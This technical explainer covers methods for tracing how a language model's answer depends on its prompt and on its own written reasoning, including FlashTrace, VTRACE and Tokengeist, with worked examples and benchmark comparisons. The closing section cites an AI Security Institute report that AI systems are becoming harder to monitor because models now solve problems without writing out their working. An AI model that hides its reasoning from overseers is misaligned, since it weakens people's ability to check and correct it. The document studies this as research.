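To follow the written route, we can trace each generated word separately and then combine the results. Let $P$ hold the direct shares from prompt tokens and $T$ the direct shares from earlier generated tokens, with one row per generated token. If $S$ holds the total shares from the prompt, then

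$$S = P + TS, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S = (I-T)^{-1}P$$

This is a Leontief inverse again. A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the series ends, as it does in a frozen pass. It has at most $n$ terms for $n$ generated tokens. If the direct shares in each generated token sum to 1, the total shares do too, because all the credit for a token goes back through earlier tokens until it reaches the prompt.

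For example, suppose a reasoning word draws 0.7 on prompt token $a$ and 0.3 on $b$. The answer draws 0.1 on $a$, 0.1 on $b$ and 0.8 on the reasoning word:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.66 & 0.34 \end{pmatrix}$$

The answer's total share from $a$ is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66, and its share from $b$ is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34. A common shortcut is to discard the credit on generated words and rescale the rest, which Pan and colleagues did for the older methods in their comparison. In this example, that would give $a$ and $b$ 0.5 each.

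Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use essentially this recursion. They take the scores from any existing attribution method, set negative ones to zero, and rescale the scores for each generated token so that they sum to 1. They argue for dropping the negative scores on the grounds that signed values oscillate and cancel as they pass through the graph. This is a drawback when the reasoning includes an option that is later rejected, because a word that counted against the answer can no longer get negative credit.

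To save computation, Walker and Ewetz trace whole sentences instead of single tokens, which brings back the proportionality assumption. If the model writes "Ann is 34 and Bob is 29" and later uses only Ann's age, the recursion still passes credit to the source of Bob's age. The assumption is less of a problem for a single written token, because its embedding is the same for every position that reads it.

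Like DePass, the recursion also credits the prompt with whatever the model supplied from training.

### FlashTrace

Tracing thousands of generated words one by one is slow. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, explains a whole span at once. It builds on the proximity measure from Information Flow Routes, but compares each source's total contribution to the span with the sum of the span's hidden states.

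This saves time because a head computes the same value vector for a source whichever position attends to it. If three positions in the span give a source attention weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, FlashTrace transforms the source's vector once and multiplies it by their sum, 0.6. For a span of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes for Information Flow Routes. Summing loses some detail because contributions to different positions can cancel.

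To trace credit from the reasoning back to the prompt, FlashTrace runs again with the reasoning as its target, weighting each reasoning token by the credit it received in the first pass. It multiplies the new prompt scores by the fraction of credit that had gone to the reasoning, then adds them to the original scores. Pan and colleagues normally make only one extra pass. If every pass left 90% of the credit on reasoning tokens, the first would assign 10% to the prompt and the second another 9%, leaving 81% on the reasoning tokens.

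As Pan and colleagues define the algorithm, the extra hop traces contributions to the hidden states at the reasoning positions, not to the scores that led the model to choose the words there. It therefore mostly follows influence through stored states, and only approximates the influence that passes through the written words.

In their tests, the clearest gains came from variable tracking, where the model has to follow a chain of assignments such as X2 = X1 through filler text. Liang and colleagues later repeated this test on the same released examples. The table shows the percentage of the relevant assignments that each method placed in its top 10% of tokens:

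| Method | Two links, Pan | Two links, Liang | Four links, Pan | Four links, Liang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Flow Routes | 13.6 | 81.2 | 25.3 | 70.1 |
| AttnLRP | 21.2 | 83.4 | 22.9 | 70.5 |
| FlashTrace | 69.8 | 72.4 | 75.5 | 68.3 |
| DeltaTrace | | 93.8 | | 71.3 |

When Liang and colleagues ranked only tokens in the passage itself, FlashTrace's results barely changed, but the two older methods went from far behind to slightly ahead. The older methods may previously have ranked tokens in the question and instructions highest, which could explain the change. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, AttnLRP found all the supporting sentences in 87.5% of examples, while FlashTrace did so in 75%, even with three extra hops. These results make it hard to attribute FlashTrace's original advantage to recursion.

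Pan and colleagues' own comparison supports this. On MoreHopQA, another set of multi-step questions, they removed the top-ranked prompt tokens in stages and measured how quickly the response became less likely. FlashTrace scored 0.127 with no extra hops, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three, where lower is better. These numbers don't support their statement that one hop significantly improves the results. Information Flow Routes scored 0.146, so most of FlashTrace's gain on this test seems to come from treating the answer as a span.

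The test also may not detect the benefit of following contributions through written words, because it keeps the response fixed and measures the probability of all of it. In the example with $a$ and $b$, suppose the model also writes a word that draws entirely on $b$ but that the answer never uses. If each direct share in a word equals the drop in that word's log-probability, removing $a$ lowers the total by 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, and removing $b$ lowers it by 0.3 + 0.1 + 1 = 1.4. A method that ranks $b$ first therefore scores better on the test, although the shares for the answer are still 0.66 for $a$ and 0.34 for $b$.

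### Adding up every path in models that read images

*Tracing the Evidence* introduces VTRACE, which follows paths of every length. It gives each pair of tokens a direct score, puts the scores in a matrix $W$, divides by the largest entry to get $\widehat{W}$, and computes

$$R = (I-\widehat{W})^{-1} - I$$

In one image, the evidence for the answer included an officer's cap. Scoring only direct links to the answer ranked the cap 164th out of 176 image patches. Following the single strongest path raised it to 51st. Adding up all paths raised it to 2nd, because many weak paths ran through words the model had already written, such as "wearing" and "badge".

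Existing methods tend to rank text above image patches, so images need another correction. VTRACE measures how much the response's log-probability falls when it blanks out the image, the text, or both, and uses these drops to compute Shapley values for the image and the text. If the drops are 2, 3 and 6 respectively, the image gets ½(2 + 6 − 3) = 2.5 and the text gets 3.5. VTRACE then rescales the patches' scores so that the image receives 2.5/6, or 42%, of the total.

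*Tracing the Evidence* compares VTRACE with seven other methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks, using Qwen3-VL-8B. When the test removed image and text tokens together, VTRACE's average deletion score was 18% lower than the best competitor's. Restricting VTRACE to direct links raised its score from 0.187 to 0.273, a much larger effect than extra hops had in FlashTrace. The number of paths may matter more for images, where the evidence often covers many patches, but the two methods also score direct links differently.

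VTRACE's scores rank tokens but aren't shares of the answer. The entries leading into a word no longer sum to 1, so long paths can gain weight. In the extreme case, if all direct scores are equal, $R$ for two tokens $k$ positions apart is $2^{k-1}$, the number of routes between them. A token's score also includes paths that pass through it, not just those that start there, so a path through two image patches counts towards both, the same double counting found in gross export figures.

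Unlike a frozen pass, VTRACE also lets a path follow a link from layer 20 with one from layer 5, because it averages direct scores over layers before combining them. Information in stored states can't move down this way because each layer feeds only higher ones. It can return from the top of the model to the bottom only through a newly written word.

Some researchers use these traces in training to decide which of the model's written words should get more credit for a correct answer. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* does this with a flow graph built from attention weights. In a similar experiment with VTRACE, giving extra weight to the 40% of response tokens with the highest scores raised a smaller model's average on eight benchmarks from 64.0% to 65.3%.

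### Tracing a conversation from its text

An agent's answer may depend on a tool result from many turns earlier. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces this dependence backward. It finds the earlier turns that best explain a statement, then the turns that explain those, until it reaches something the user or the system prompt supplied. When it reaches a tool result, it continues from the request that produced it.

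In one conversation, an airline agent promises a full refund from the customer's travel insurance. A single-pass trace gives the highest score to the preceding turn, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. The recursive trace leads to an earlier decision about eligibility, and from there to the customer's health reason and the user ID that the agent used to look up the booking.

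On TauBench, a set of customer-service conversations, recursion raised the average fraction of original sources found from 18% to 87%. This is better evidence for recursion than the deletion tests, because a method has to identify the earlier turns rather than predict the probability of fixed words. However, it is evidence more about the text than about the model that wrote it, because GPT-4.1 produced the conversations and the attention weights came from other models that read the transcripts afterwards. Language models also wrote most of the reference answers, and people checked samples of them.

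### Why a word's score doesn't explain its choice

The recursion treats a token's share of a word's score as its share of responsibility for the model writing that word. But the model's choice also depends on the scores of the other words. Suppose "left" scores 5.0, "right" scores 4.9, and the model always picks the word with the highest score. Token $a$ contributes 3 to both scores, while $b$ contributes 0.2 to "left" and nothing to "right". Subtracting $b$'s contribution would change the choice to "right", but subtracting $a$'s would not, even though $a$ has a much larger share of the score for "left".

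| Prompt | Score for "left" | Score for "right" | Word written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.0 | 4.9 | left |
| Without $a$ | 2.0 | 1.9 | left |
| Without $b$ | 4.8 | 4.9 | right |

Suppose token $a$ accounts for 60% of the score for "left" and $b$ for 4%, but only removing $b$ changes the word the model writes, which could then change all the reasoning that follows. Tracing the difference between the scores for "left" and the competing word would identify $b$, but we would have to choose a competing word at every step. Models also usually sample at random from the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to either word, and no token in the prompt determines which one is drawn.

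To directly measure how a prompt affects later tokens through the text the model writes, researchers would need to change the prompt, let the model write new responses, and compare many samples. The deletion tests for FlashTrace, VTRACE and DeltaTrace keep the original response instead.

Errors also accumulate along a chain. If each step assigns 90% of its credit correctly and mistakes never cancel, 59% of the credit is still correct after five steps and 35% after ten. Pan and colleagues suggest that accumulated noise is why extra hops didn't help.

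Newer models may also do less of their reasoning in written text. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that several properties that help with monitoring AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For models tested earlier, the limit was problems that take about 6 minutes.

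When a model solves a problem without writing out intermediate steps, the recursion has no text to follow between the question and the answer, so a trace has to explain the whole solution through hidden states.
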